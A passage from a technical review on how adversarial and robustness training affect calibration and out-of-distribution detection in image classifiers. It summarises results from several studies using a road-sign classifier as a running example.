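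The figures for ordinary models are too high to be ECE as researchers normally compute it. Most of these networks classified about 95% of clean images correctly. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, overconfidence can add at most about 0.05 to their ECE. The paper defines ECE with an adjustable exponent, and a large exponent makes the result depend mostly on the worst bin, which may explain the 0.67. The figures are therefore not comparable with those of other studies. Some of the robust models also had extra training data, while the ordinary models trained for the study had none, so adversarial training may not account for all of the difference between the two groups.

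For a monitor, it matters more whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Grabinski and colleagues measured this with AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. They report these figures for two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture:

| Network | Clean | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93% | 28% | 91% |
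| Adversarial training | 88% | 96% | 98% |

Under PGD, the ordinary network's confidence tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Adversarial training fixed this. On clean images, however, the ordinary network's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. On average across all the CIFAR-10 models, the ordinary and robust groups did this about equally well on clean images. On clean ImageNet photographs, the ordinary baseline did it best, although that comparison included only five robust models.

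The advantage also shrank on attacks unlike those in training. When the researchers used confidence to pick out misclassified images made with the Squares attack, ordinary models did almost as well as robust ones. They concluded that adversarially trained models overfit to gradient-based attacks such as PGD. On naturally corrupted images, the robust CIFAR-10 models were less overconfident across the corruptions. But their confidence was a worse guide to errors when the corruption was fog or a change in brightness, contrast or saturation, all of which alter an image's colours. Fog and changing light are among the most common problems for a car's camera.

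Part of the benefit may come from network design. One robust network used a downsampling step meant to avoid artefacts as the image shrinks. Its AUROC on clean images was 89%, compared with 85% for another robust network of the same basic architecture and 90% for an ordinary one.

### Underconfidence and temperature

The 71 robust models came from the leaderboard of RobustBench, a project that tests published defences against a standard set of attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) found that most CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ perturbations were underconfident. Their ECE averaged 21% and reached 70% in one case, while the ordinary model's was 4%.

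This is compatible with the finding that robust models are less overconfident. If training lowers a model's confidence on every image, it lowers confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones. A classifier that gets 85% of images right with an average confidence of 64% has an ECE of at least 21 points, even if it is rarely sure of a wrong answer. The hedging argument at the start of this section predicts this result, since training rewards low confidence near a boundary whether or not the unperturbed image is hard to classify.

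Temperature rescaling is a simple repair. It divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax:

pᵢ(x) = exp( fᵢ(x)/T ) / Σⱼ exp( fⱼ(x)/T )

A T below 1 raises confidence, and a T above 1 lowers it. With two classes and logits of 1 and 0, the model's confidence is 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. Croce and colleagues searched for the T that gave each model the lowest ECE, and for most robust models it was below 1. Rescaling greatly reduced the gap between robust and ordinary models, but did not close it.

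Rescaling with a single number, T, can fix a model that is underconfident on every image. But if a model is underconfident on stop signs and overconfident on speed limits, any T that helps with one makes the other worse, so some error remains. Rescaling also does little for a monitor. With two classes, it never changes which of two images gets the higher confidence.

Most models trained against ℓ2 perturbations were also underconfident. One exception had an ECE of 1.41% before rescaling, compared with 3.71% for the ordinary model, which is close to what Krumpl and colleagues found for their ℓ2 model. After rescaling, which only requires fitting one number on held-out data, the best robust model scored 1.00% and the ordinary one 1.11%, so adversarial training improves calibration little for an engineer who can rescale.

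A more worrying result comes from *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), which compared a wide range of adversarial training methods under the same architectures, data augmentation and attacks. Several methods raised accuracy under attack but made the ranking of predictions by uncertainty worse. This harms selective classification, in which a model declines to answer when it is least certain. With a worse ranking, a car that reads road signs would decline to classify some signs it could read correctly and act on some it misread.

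The same paper proposes a training method that models uncertainty explicitly and trains the model to make matching predictions on clean and attacked images. It reports a better trade-off between robustness and uncertainty than earlier methods. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (Cheng, Modi and colleagues, 2025) addresses underconfidence by adding "inverse" adversarial examples to training, chosen to expose cases where the model is less confident than it should be. Both results suggest that unreliable confidence comes partly from the usual training objective and isn't an unavoidable consequence of robustness.

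### Why easily attacked inputs matter

Another argument for the optimistic view comes from ordinary networks. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changed the network's answer on each test image. They sorted the images into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest to attack, and compared average confidence with accuracy in each group.

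An image that is easy to attack lies close to the boundary between two classes, so the network should be less sure about it. Confidence was lower on easily attacked images, but accuracy was lower still. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these images were the most overconfident, while ECE was close to zero for the images that were hardest to attack. ImageNet followed the same general trend, except that the most easily attacked group was relatively well calibrated. The researchers suggest that more training data and less overfitting may explain the exception.

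They used the pattern to improve training. Label smoothing replaces a target of 100% for the correct class with a softer one:

target for the correct class = 1 − s + s/Z

where Z is the number of classes and s is the amount of smoothing. With forty signs and s = 0.2, the target is 80.5%. Qin and colleagues gave each group of training images its own s. After each pass through the data, they lowered the target for any group whose confidence exceeded its accuracy on validation images, and raised it in the opposite case. Easily attacked images therefore tended to get softer labels.

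On CIFAR-10, this method reduced ECE from 2.5% to 0.6%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ECE fell from 16.7% to 6.4%, compared with 10.1% for ordinary label smoothing. The method also helped networks trained on CIFAR-10 flag unfamiliar classes from CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 88.5% against 83.2% for ordinary label smoothing.

This is good evidence that models need to be less confident on easily attacked inputs. It is much weaker evidence for adversarial training, because the method trains only on clean images and changes their labels. The study also included one form of adversarial training designed to lower confidence on attacked images. The resulting network's ECE was 2.4% on CIFAR-10, about the same as an ordinary network's, and 8.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 6.1% for an ordinary network. Training a model to be less confident near a decision boundary seems to help, but standard adversarial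 training trains it to keep the original label there.

### Images with matching features

Confidence is only one place to look for blindness. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied a network's features, h(x), instead. They took two photographs, x₁ and x₂, and used gradient descent to look for a change to the first that gave it the features of the second:

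minimize over δ: ‖ h(x₁ + δ) − h(x₂) ‖₂

This was easy with an ordinary ResNet-50. The altered image still looked like x₁, but its features almost matched those of x₂. With a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against ℓ2 perturbations, the altered image came to look like x₂. When the researchers limited the size of δ, the ordinary network's features could still match closely under a tight limit. The robust network's features could not match closely until the limit was much larger than ε, the distance within which training had required a stable answer.

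To match a target image's features in the robust network, the search generally had to reproduce the target's main visible content, so the features contained that content. This counts against the claim that robust models are insensitive to changes in content. If a network's features contained nothing about the symbol inside a sign's red rim, a search could match the features of a new sign without reproducing its symbol, and the result would probably keep whatever the starting image had in that place.

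The result also held for unfamiliar images. The main experiments used nine broad groups of animals, such as dogs, birds and insects. When the target came from a class outside the training data, or was a structured random pattern, the search still produced an image that resembled it. Apparently the robust network had learned to keep more than what distinguished its nine groups. This is the most direct reason to expect that a forty-first sign would leave a trace in the features, even if the classifier labelled it "speed limit".

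The search follows gradients from a starting image, so its failure to find a mismatched pair doesn't prove that none exists. The reconstructions resembled their targets only in broad content, so they could have lost a detail such as a small symbol. The training ε was also small, so the experiment doesn't contradict the harm that Tramèr and colleagues found at large ε on handwritten digits.

A detector may also miss an unfamiliar sign even when the sign's features reflect the difference. A nearest-neighbour detector flags a new sign only if its features are further from those of the training signs than a typical familiar sign's are. Two signs can have clearly different features that both lie well within the normal range. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), an otherwise favourable review of robustness research, also described the similarity between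 robust features and human intuition as still needing confirmation.

### When robust models are more confident

Adversarially trained models tend to be less overconfident because their confidence is lower overall. Models made robust to distribution shift can show the reverse pattern. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary and robust models on fourteen shifts, such as new camera locations, new species of bear, and drawings in place of photographs. Developers had made the robust models by removing misleading inputs, giving more weight to examples that broke a misleading pattern, or training only the last layer of a pretrained network, rather than by adversarial training. Most of these methods fall outside robustness training as defined here, but they share its aim of making a model ignore changes that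 shouldn't matter.

The researchers first rescaled every model's confidence using familiar data. On the shifted data, the robust model was more confident than the ordinary one in twelve of the fourteen cases, usually because it was more accurate. In one test, the ordinary model had learned to recognize waterbirds partly by the water behind them. On the group of images where this caused the most errors, it was right 60% of the time with an average confidence of 78%, while the robust model was right 88% of the time with an average confidence of 93%. Rescaling did not keep either group of models calibrated on unfamiliar images, but the robust models' calibration worsened less. Average ECE rose from about 2% for both groups on familiar data to 6.8% for robust models and 11.3% for ordinary ones across the fourteen shifts.

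Confidence did not always follow accuracy. On Landcover, a task of classifying land from satellite data, the robust model was about five points more accurate but six points less confident on data from Africa, which was absent from training.

Higher confidence that comes with higher accuracy suits an alarm meant only to catch misread signs, but it hides the change from an alarm meant to catch any covariate shift. In one of the fourteen tests, a robust model trained on CIFAR-10 failed by both standards. On similar photographs from another collection, its accuracy fell from 92% to 85%, but its average confidence rose from 91% to 93%. The ordinary model's average confidence fell from 97% to 88%.

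## Detecting unfamiliar images after robust training

Krumpl and colleagues compared how well 21 detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar images when attached to 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. This directly tests whether robustness training weakens detection, because the network design and the detectors stay the same. The eight sets of unfamiliar images ranged from classes that resemble ImageNet's to handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, and synthetic images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor. None of the networks was trained to improve detection. The researchers also re-tuned the detectors' settings for each network, using held-out familiar and unfamiliar images, so the results don't simply reflect settings chosen for ordinary networks.

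### The cost of a larger perturbation size

Ten of the networks had adversarial training against ℓ2 perturbations, with ε ranging from 0 to 5. These are the results for six of them and for a network with standard training, with AUROC averaged over all detectors and image sets:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 3.6% | 89.1% |
| ε = 0 (control) | 75.9% | 3.5% | 88.9% |
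| ε = 0.1 | 74.9% | 2.2% | 88.5% |
| ε = 0.5 | 73.2% | 1.6% | 87.5% |
| ε = 1 | 70.5% | 3.4% | 86.0% |
| ε = 3 | 62.9% | 9.1% | 79.9% |
| ε = 5 | 56.2% | 12.7% | 74.5% |

The loss is small enough to ignore for most purposes up to ε = 0.5, but it is serious at ε = 5, where the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as more familiar than a random familiar one rises from 11% to 26%. Each row of the table comes from a single network, so a one-point difference between two rows could be luck, but AUROC falls at every step. It also falls across five networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, from 87.3% at ε = 0.5/255 to 70.6% at ε = 8/255.

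The largest ε in the table is far below the ℓ2 size of 30 at which Gaziv and colleagues changed most people's answers, so training rarely, if ever, rewarded these networks for keeping the same answer when an image's class had really changed. If invariance caused the decline, the networks must have become insensitive to changes much larger than those they trained on. The fall in accuracy is another possible cause, which the last part of this section examines.

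The decline also depends on the detector. It is steep for scores based on output probabilities, such as maximum softmax probability, and modest for nearest-neighbour distance and fDBD, which measures how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes. An engineer who makes a network robust and still uses a confidence threshold to flag unfamiliar images should expect a larger decline than the average in the table.

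### Accurate networks that detect badly

Across the 56 networks, Krumpl and colleagues found that detection first rises with accuracy and then falls, although many researchers had assumed that a better classifier would also give better detection. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 for networks up to the standard network's accuracy, −0.08 for those above it, and 0.04 for all the networks together. Adversarially trained networks make up most of the rising part, so it largely repeats the table above in reverse order.

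The falling part comes from newer training methods that raise accuracy. MixUp blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and splits the label by area. Krumpl and colleagues report that the MixUp network had an accuracy of 77.6% and an AUROC of 84.1%, while the CutMix network had an accuracy of 78.6% and an AUROC of 79.7%. The TorchVision 2 recipe combines both methods with label smoothing and other regularization. It produced the most accurate of the 56 networks, at 80.9%, but that network's AUROC was 74.3%. The network trained at ε = 5 detected unfamiliar images equally well but classified only 56% of familiar ones correctly.

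These methods seem to hurt detection by making the features less spread out. Compared with the standard network, the total variance of the features on ImageNet test images was 43% lower with MixUp, 68% lower with CutMix and 76% lower with TorchVision 2. The highest logits of familiar and unfamiliar images also overlapped more. When the highest logit was used as the score and photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist as the unfamiliar images, FPR95 rose from 31% for the standard network to 58% with MixUp, 71% with CutMix and 78% with TorchVision 2.

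MixUp and CutMix are data augmentation methods, but they don't fit the definition of robustness training very well. They change the target along with the image, so the network isn't rewarded for giving the same answer. Detection still gets much worse with them, so a large drop doesn't require training the network to ignore perturbations.

AugMix fits the definition better. It makes several randomly altered copies of each photograph and penalizes the network if its predictions for them differ. The AugMix network had an AUROC of 89.7%, the highest of all 56, and slightly higher accuracy than the standard network. Of the 22 networks trained with some form of augmentation, 17 had an AUROC within two points of the standard network's or above it. This is good evidence against the broadest version of the suppression claim. Training a network to ignore blur, colour changes or similar alterations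 doesn't generally prevent the detection of new classes. For the road-sign classifier, adding snow to the training photographs looks much less risky than adversarial training at a large ε.

### Matching the detector to the network

Krumpl and colleagues also used an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in AUROC among its possible sources. The kind of unfamiliar image accounted for 34% of the variation, the choice of network for 10% and the choice of detector for 7%. The pairing of network and detector accounted for another 21%, beyond their separate effects. When the image sets closest to ImageNet, on which every detector performed poorly, were excluded, the pairing's share rose to 34%.

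The performance of ReAct, a detector that cuts off unusually large activations before computing the energy score, can vary greatly between networks. ReAct relies on a pattern found in ordinary networks, where unfamiliar images produce lower and more variable activations than familiar ones. On iNaturalist, its FPR95 was 17% with the standard network but 89% with TorchVision 2, whose activations no longer follow that pattern. GRAM, which uses statistics from shallow to deep layers, lost only 1.7 points of AUROC on average when moved from the standard network to the others.

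A developer who makes a network robust therefore can't assume that the detector that worked best before will still be the best, even if they re-tune its settings. Krumpl and colleagues recommend using detectors based on distances or feature statistics for networks with unusual training, or else comparing detectors again for each network. They studied one architecture in detail. In a small check with four vision transformers, higher accuracy also did not bring better detection, but none of the four was adversarially trained.

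### Earlier evidence from CIFAR-10

Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020) reported much larger losses in an earlier study, *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD adversarial training at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 8/255, and measured each detector's FPR95 on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar set.

One of their detectors was ODIN, which divides the logits by a large temperature, nudges every input in the direction that raises the network's confidence, and then uses the highest probability as its score. Another was the Mahalanobis distance. These are the shares of unfamiliar images that passed unflagged:

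| Unfamiliar images | ODIN, ordinary network | ODIN, robust network | Mahalanobis, ordinary network | Mahalanobis, robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 24.7% | 72.8% | 7.3% | 46.0% |
| VOC12 (photographs of objects) | 17.8% | 65.3% | 10.8% | 63.5% |
| Photographs from the internet | 30.3% | 70.9% | 76.5% | 73.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 28.2% | 77.9% | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 13.3% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
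| Uniform noise | 12.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ODIN got worse on every set. The Mahalanobis distance got much worse on two sets of photographs but barely changed on the other four sets. It had already failed on the internet photographs, so it could not get much worse there. Switching from a Wide ResNet to a DenseNet changed the ImageNet results much less, moving ODIN from 24.7% to 29.2% and the Mahalanobis distance from 7.3% to 8.3%. The losses on photographs are therefore unlikely to be ordinary variation between networks.

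ODIN's small change to each image may work poorly on a robust network, which responds less to tiny changes. This could explain part of ODIN's failure, but not the Mahalanobis distance's failure on ImageNet and VOC12. Song and colleagues also plotted the last convolutional layer's features in two dimensions. Familiar and unfamiliar images formed separate groups in the ordinary network but overlapped considerably in the robust one. Reducing many dimensions to two can distort distances, so the plot is weaker evidence than the detection rates.

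Two other detectors, which used example outliers in training, also missed more unfamiliar photographs after adversarial training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that training with such outliers improved detection of semantic shift but could significantly hurt accuracy under covariate shift.

Adversarial training did help against deliberate attacks. Song and colleagues altered unfamiliar images by up to 8 units per pixel, trying to make each one pass the detector and receive a chosen wrong label. With ODIN as the detector, every attacked ImageNet image did both on the ordinary network. On the robust network, 49.2% passed the detector and 20.0% did both. With the Mahalanobis distance as the detector, 88.7% passed on the ordinary network and 47.9% on the robust one.

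ODIN was less safe than the 49.2% suggests, because unaltered ImageNet pictures passed the same detector 72.8% of the time. An attacker who only wanted to avoid detection would have succeeded more often without changing the pictures. The attack had to force a particular label as well as avoid detection, and trying to force the label apparently made many pictures easier to flag. *HALO* (2025) also argues that adversarial training for classification isn't enough to protect a detector from attack.

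Croce and colleagues repeated the test on unaltered images with a wider range of robust CIFAR-10 models, using maximum softmax probability and three sets of unfamiliar images: CIFAR-100, house numbers and textures. Models trained against ℓ∞ perturbations by various methods were worse at detection than ordinary models, while those trained against ℓ2 perturbations did about as well. The difference may reflect the size of the perturbations more than the norm. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image allows changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.7, while the benchmark's ℓ2 limit is 0.5. That would match the ImageNet results, where detection suffered little at small ε.

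In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) found that robust training barely weakened detection on CIFAR-10. They trained networks to gather each class tightly in feature space and scored images by nearest-neighbour distance. Without adversarial training, their main network had an AUROC of 96.1% on unattacked images. Adversarial training lowered this to 94.9%, and also steering training towards flatter regions of the loss brought it back to 95.8%. On images attacked with PGD, adversarial training raised AUROC from 72.0% to 94.7%.

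On a simpler version of the network, adversarial training improved detection of unattacked images from 88.4% to 94.1%. But 88.4% was a low starting point, since another nearest-neighbour detector in the same study reached 96.6% without adversarial training. Li and colleagues also trained with a milder attack than usual, one that scales down its perturbation once the network gives a wrong answer. When they trained on PGD or FGSM perturbations instead, FPR95 averaged above 80% under most attacks. The study shows that adversarial training doesn't have to reduce detection much when the training also shapes the features, but it doesn't show that standard adversarial training is harmless.

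### Counting the classifier's own mistakes

All these comparisons treat a familiar image as one to accept, even if the network misclassifies it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, object that a misread familiar image is also dangerous and deserves an alarm. They propose judging a detector by whether it keeps the network's correct answers and rejects its wrong ones. Their measure is the detection error rate:

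DER = (correct answers rejected + wrong answers kept) / all test images

Any answer to an image from a new class counts as wrong. DER99 sets the threshold to accept 99% of the training images that the network classifies correctly. Suppose the road-sign classifier is given 100 signs. It classifies 70 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and the other 20 belong to none of its classes. If the detector rejects 5 of the correct answers and accepts 12 of the 30 wrong answers, its DER is 17%.

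Zhu and colleagues averaged DER99 over four sets of new classes, three sets of ImageNet classes in unfamiliar forms (such as cartoons and corrupted photographs), and ImageNet's validation images. With maximum softmax probability, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an average DER99 of 32%. They also tested eight ResNet-50s with ℓ2 adversarial training. Small values of ε made little difference, but at ε = 1 the error rate was 15 percentage points higher than for the ordinary ResNet-50.

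The loss looks far larger than the three points of AUROC that Krumpl and colleagues found at the same ε, partly because DER also counts the network's own mistakes. At ε = 1, a network misclassifies more familiar images, and the detector must catch these too. DER99 also depends on one very permissive threshold, while AUROC averages over all thresholds. If adversarial training leaves a network unsure about even a small share of the training images it gets right, the threshold must be low enough to accept most of them, and many wrong answers will pass too.

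The human-centric standard, like failure detection, ought to favour robust networks. Zhu and colleagues included corrupted and restyled images, where robustness could have helped, but average performance still got worse. Half of their test sets contain only new classes, though, so the average could hide an improvement on the other half.

The choice of standard also affects which detector looks best. Maximum softmax probability was among the best detectors on Zhu and colleagues' robust networks, while Krumpl and colleagues found that adversarial training weakened scores based on output probabilities the most. These findings are compatible, because low confidence often means that a familiar image is hard to classify. Zhu and colleagues reward a detector for rejecting such an image if the network misclassifies it, but a standard OOD test counts the rejection as a false alarm. On an ordinary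 ResNet-50, the FPR95 of maximum softmax probability was 28 points worse than that of GradNorm, a gradient-based detector, when all validation images counted as familiar, but 17 points better when only correctly classified images did.

### Better calibration with a weaker alarm

In the ImageNet table, calibration (measured by ECE) improves up to ε = 0.5 while detection declines, and beyond that both get worse. Calibration probably worsens after that point because adversarial training, having first lowered confidence towards accuracy, then pushed it below accuracy, into the underconfidence that Croce and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

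Detection depends on the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. Suppose that the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the averages are μ_ID and μ_OOD. The difference between a random familiar score and a random unfamiliar one is then also normal, with mean μ_ID − μ_OOD and standard deviation σ√2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

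AUROC = Φ( (μ_ID − μ_OOD) / (σ√2) )

Here Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable is less than t. Real confidence can't exceed 1, so this is a simplification, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

Take two invented versions of the road-sign classifier, both with σ = 0.15:

| | Ordinary version | Robust version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar signs | 80% | 60% |
| Average confidence on familiar signs | 0.90 | 0.60 |
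| Average confidence on unfamiliar signs | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Gap between accuracy and confidence | 10 points | 0 points |
| Detection AUROC | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Unfamiliar signs that pass when 95% of familiar ones do | 36% | 74% |

The robust version's confidence is 0.30 lower on familiar signs but only 0.15 lower on unfamiliar ones, so the two groups overlap more and the alarm misses about twice as many unfamiliar signs. This happens even though the robust version seems improved in two ways, with average confidence that matches its accuracy and lower confidence on unfamiliar signs.

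Detection gets worse only when the gap shrinks faster than the spread, so lower confidence alone doesn't harm it. If σ had also halved, to 0.075, the robust version's AUROC would still be 0.92, because the gap would be as large as before relative to the spread. Grabinski and colleagues' finding that robust models are less overconfident is therefore compatible with both better and worse detection.

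### Whether lower accuracy explains the loss

Strong adversarial training makes a network more stable but less accurate. At ε = 5, the ImageNet network's accuracy was 20 points below the standard network's. A network that has learned its familiar classes badly may also be bad at detecting unfamiliar images, even if it has not become too invariant.

Label noise produces a similar pattern without robustness training. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained 396 classifiers on data with and without wrong labels and tested 20 detectors on each. When 9% of CIFAR-10's training labels were wrong, the median AUROC fell by more than 5%. Many detectors could barely tell misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The median AUROC for maximum softmax probability on that comparison was about 50%, the same as guessing. A network that makes more mistakes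 on familiar images therefore raises more false alarms, even if it treats unfamiliar images as before.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate, because overall AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = a · AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) · AUROC(incorrect)

Here a is the network's accuracy, and the two terms compare unfamiliar images with correctly and incorrectly classified familiar ones, respectively. In Krumpl and colleagues' study, the terms differed by roughly 10 points on average, so a 20-point fall in accuracy would lower AUROC by about 2 points if nothing else changed. At ε = 5, AUROC fell by nearly 15 points. For maximum softmax probability, the terms differed by 23 points, which gives an expected loss of about 5 points. Both terms also followed the rise-then-fall pattern, so low-accuracy networks tended to be worse at distinguishing unfamiliar images even from familiar ones they classified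 correctly.

Accuracy could still matter in a way the formula doesn't capture, because a poorly trained network may have weaker features throughout, which would lower both terms at once. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found signs that the kind of label noise matters as well as the loss of accuracy. At the same rate of wrong labels, different kinds of noise gave similar accuracy but different detection performance. Randomly scrambled labels did the most harm and led to low confidence on all familiar images. Adversarial training also lowers confidence broadly, so it could harm detection in a similar way without the network losing its sensitivity to new content.

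Networks of similar accuracy offer a better comparison. Krumpl and colleagues' results include two useful pairs:

| Training | Accuracy | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Restyled photographs only | 60.2% | 84.7% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 size 3 | 62.9% | 79.9% |
| MoCo v3, 100 epochs | 69.0% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ size 2/255 | 69.1% | 83.4% |

MoCo v3 learns features from unlabelled images before a final layer learns the classes. At 69% accuracy, the adversarially trained network detected unfamiliar images almost as well as the MoCo network, so lower accuracy could explain nearly all of its drop in detection performance. At about 60%, the adversarially trained network was five points worse at detection despite being slightly more accurate. Something other than lower accuracy therefore seems to hurt detection at large ε.

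The harm to detection may come from something specific to adversarial training at large ε, such as the insensitivity to pixel changes it teaches or the way it compresses the differences between logits, rather than from invariance in general. Training on restyled photographs, which keep an object's shape but replace its texture, also teaches a network to ignore a change in its input, but it did less harm. Each comparison involves only two networks, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

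Two other results suggest that accuracy is not the whole explanation. One of the 56 networks had random spatial filters that stayed fixed while the rest of the network was trained. Its accuracy was 74.9%, close to the standard network's, but its AUROC was 79.8%. Croce and colleagues found that extra training data reduced the loss of accuracy from robust training on CIFAR-10 but did not improve detection as it did for ordinary models. If low accuracy were the main problem, the extra data should have helped detection too.

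A controlled experiment could test whether adversarial training harms detection only by lowering accuracy. Researchers would train one group of networks adversarially at several values of ε, and a second group normally but weakened to the same accuracies, for example by using fewer training images or stopping early. Label noise would be a poor way to weaken them because it separately affects confidence. Each network would need several training runs, detectors fitted to that network, and a separate AUROC for correctly classified images. If lower accuracy is the only cause, both groups should detect unfamiliar images equally well at the same accuracy. If adversarial training does further harm, the adversarially trained networks should do worse at the same accuracy, and the gap should grow with ε.

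Such a gap would not prove that invariance is responsible. The researchers would also need to measure how far each network's features move when an image changes from a familiar class to an unfamiliar one. If invariance is the cause, the adversarially trained networks should mainly miss unfamiliar images whose differences from familiar ones barely move the features, whereas general damage to the network should spread the misses more evenly.

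## Is the signal destroyed or only moved?

When detection gets worse after robustness training, the network may no longer represent the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, or it may still represent it at a layer or in a form that the detector doesn't use. A benchmark score doesn't distinguish these cases. An engineer can recover a signal that has moved by fitting a new detector, but if the signal is gone, they have to train the network differently or monitor something else.

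### Losing a signal at a layer

Any score that a detector computes from one layer has the form S(x) = s(h_ℓ(x)), where h_ℓ(x) stands for the activations of layer ℓ. For two inputs x and x′,

if h_ℓ(x) = h_ℓ(x′), then S(x) = S(x′)

whatever the function s is. A better threshold or a larger detector can't separate the two inputs. Later layers depend only on layer ℓ, so the inputs also match from there to the output. Earlier layers may still differ, and so do the inputs themselves. When Jacobsen and colleagues built pairs of images with matched logits, the difference was missing from the logits but present in the entries that the classifier ignored. To say that training erased a signal is therefore incomplete without saying at which layer.

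*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard language model almost surely gives different prompts different activations at the last token. The squared distance between two prompts' activations is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of weights. For any two prompts, some weights give different activations, which rules out the first case, and random initialization followed by gradient descent lands in the thin set with probability zero. Billions of comparisons across six models turned up no exact match. The guarantee can fail if engineers round the weights to fewer bits, and it doesn't cover non-smooth activation functions such as the ReLU units in most ResNets.

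A monitor can use a difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs only if it is large compared with the ordinary variation among familiar inputs and can be found with a realistic amount of data. If no practical detector fitted at a layer can use the signal, it is effectively erased there for monitoring purposes.

### Feature collapse

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, use the name feature collapse for the mapping of unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones. In their example, each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from a few random flips. The best possible classifier ignores x₂.

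Suppose the input is x = (1, 1000). Its second number is a thousand standard deviations from the average, so the input is far from the training data. But a network that has learned the feature h(x) = x₁ gives it the value 1, the same value it gives the ordinary input (1, 0), so a detector that uses only h can't flag one without flagging the other.

Ordinary training alone can cause this, because the classification loss doesn't reward the network for keeping x₂. Adversarial training could make it worse. An ordinary network may still depend somewhat on x₂ by accident, and adversarial training penalizes that dependence because an attacker who can change x₂ could exploit it.

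Collapse is sometimes desirable. A value of 1,000 for x₂ should raise an alarm if x₂ is a patient's blood test, but the model should ignore it if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet, an example van Amersfoort and colleagues suggest. The training labels are the same in both cases, so the network can't learn from them which case applies. The engineer of the road-sign classifier wants the network to collapse snow but not an unknown symbol, and has to build that preference into the training somehow.

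Test accuracy does not reveal feature collapse either. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) illustrates this with two moons, a toy dataset in which two classes of points form interlocking crescents. Networks with the same accuracy differed in whether their features had collapsed.

### Bounding sensitivity from both sides

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, state what a network's features need in order to avoid both excessive sensitivity and collapse:

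L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′), with 0 < L₁ < L₂

Here d is a distance between inputs, and the constants L₁ and L₂ are the same for every pair of inputs. This is a two-sided Lipschitz, or bi-Lipschitz, condition. Robustness requires the upper bound, which prevents a small change in the input from moving the features far, while detection requires the lower bound, which prevents two very different inputs from having nearly the same features.

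In the example above, suppose L₁ = 0.1 and L₂ = 2. Nearly all training inputs lie within 4 units of the origin, so their features lie at most 16 apart. The input (1, 1000) is at least 996 from each of them, so its features are at least 99 from theirs. A nearest-neighbour detector would flag it easily.

The two bounds don't contradict each other, but standard adversarial training rewards only stability. A function that gives every input the same features satisfies the upper bound for any L₂ but fails the lower bound. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* argues that a smaller upper constant by itself increases collapse because it concentrates the features around their average, but this seems too simple. Halving every feature would halve both constants, yet the Mahalanobis distance would stay the same because it divides by the spread of the features. Training harms detection only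 if it shrinks the differences that mark unfamiliar inputs more than it shrinks ordinary variation.

van Amersfoort and colleagues tried to enforce both sides with a penalty during training. Their network gives each class a centre in feature space and treats distance from the nearest centre as uncertainty. With K_c as the score for class c, the penalty is

λ · ( ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1 )²

where λ sets its strength. The penalty grows when the gradient is larger than 1 and also when it is smaller. On two moons, a one-sided version that penalized only large gradients left the network certain about regions far from any training point, while the two-sided version made it uncertain there.

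On CIFAR-10, the two-sided penalty raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 86.1% to 92.7% and lowered accuracy by one point. An ordinary softmax classifier scored an AUROC of 90.6%, so much of the gain came from fixing a weakness in the distance-based design. When the model was trained on small pictures of clothing and had to detect handwritten digits, a weak penalty raised AUROC from 94.8% to 95.5%, but stronger ones lowered it to about 93%.

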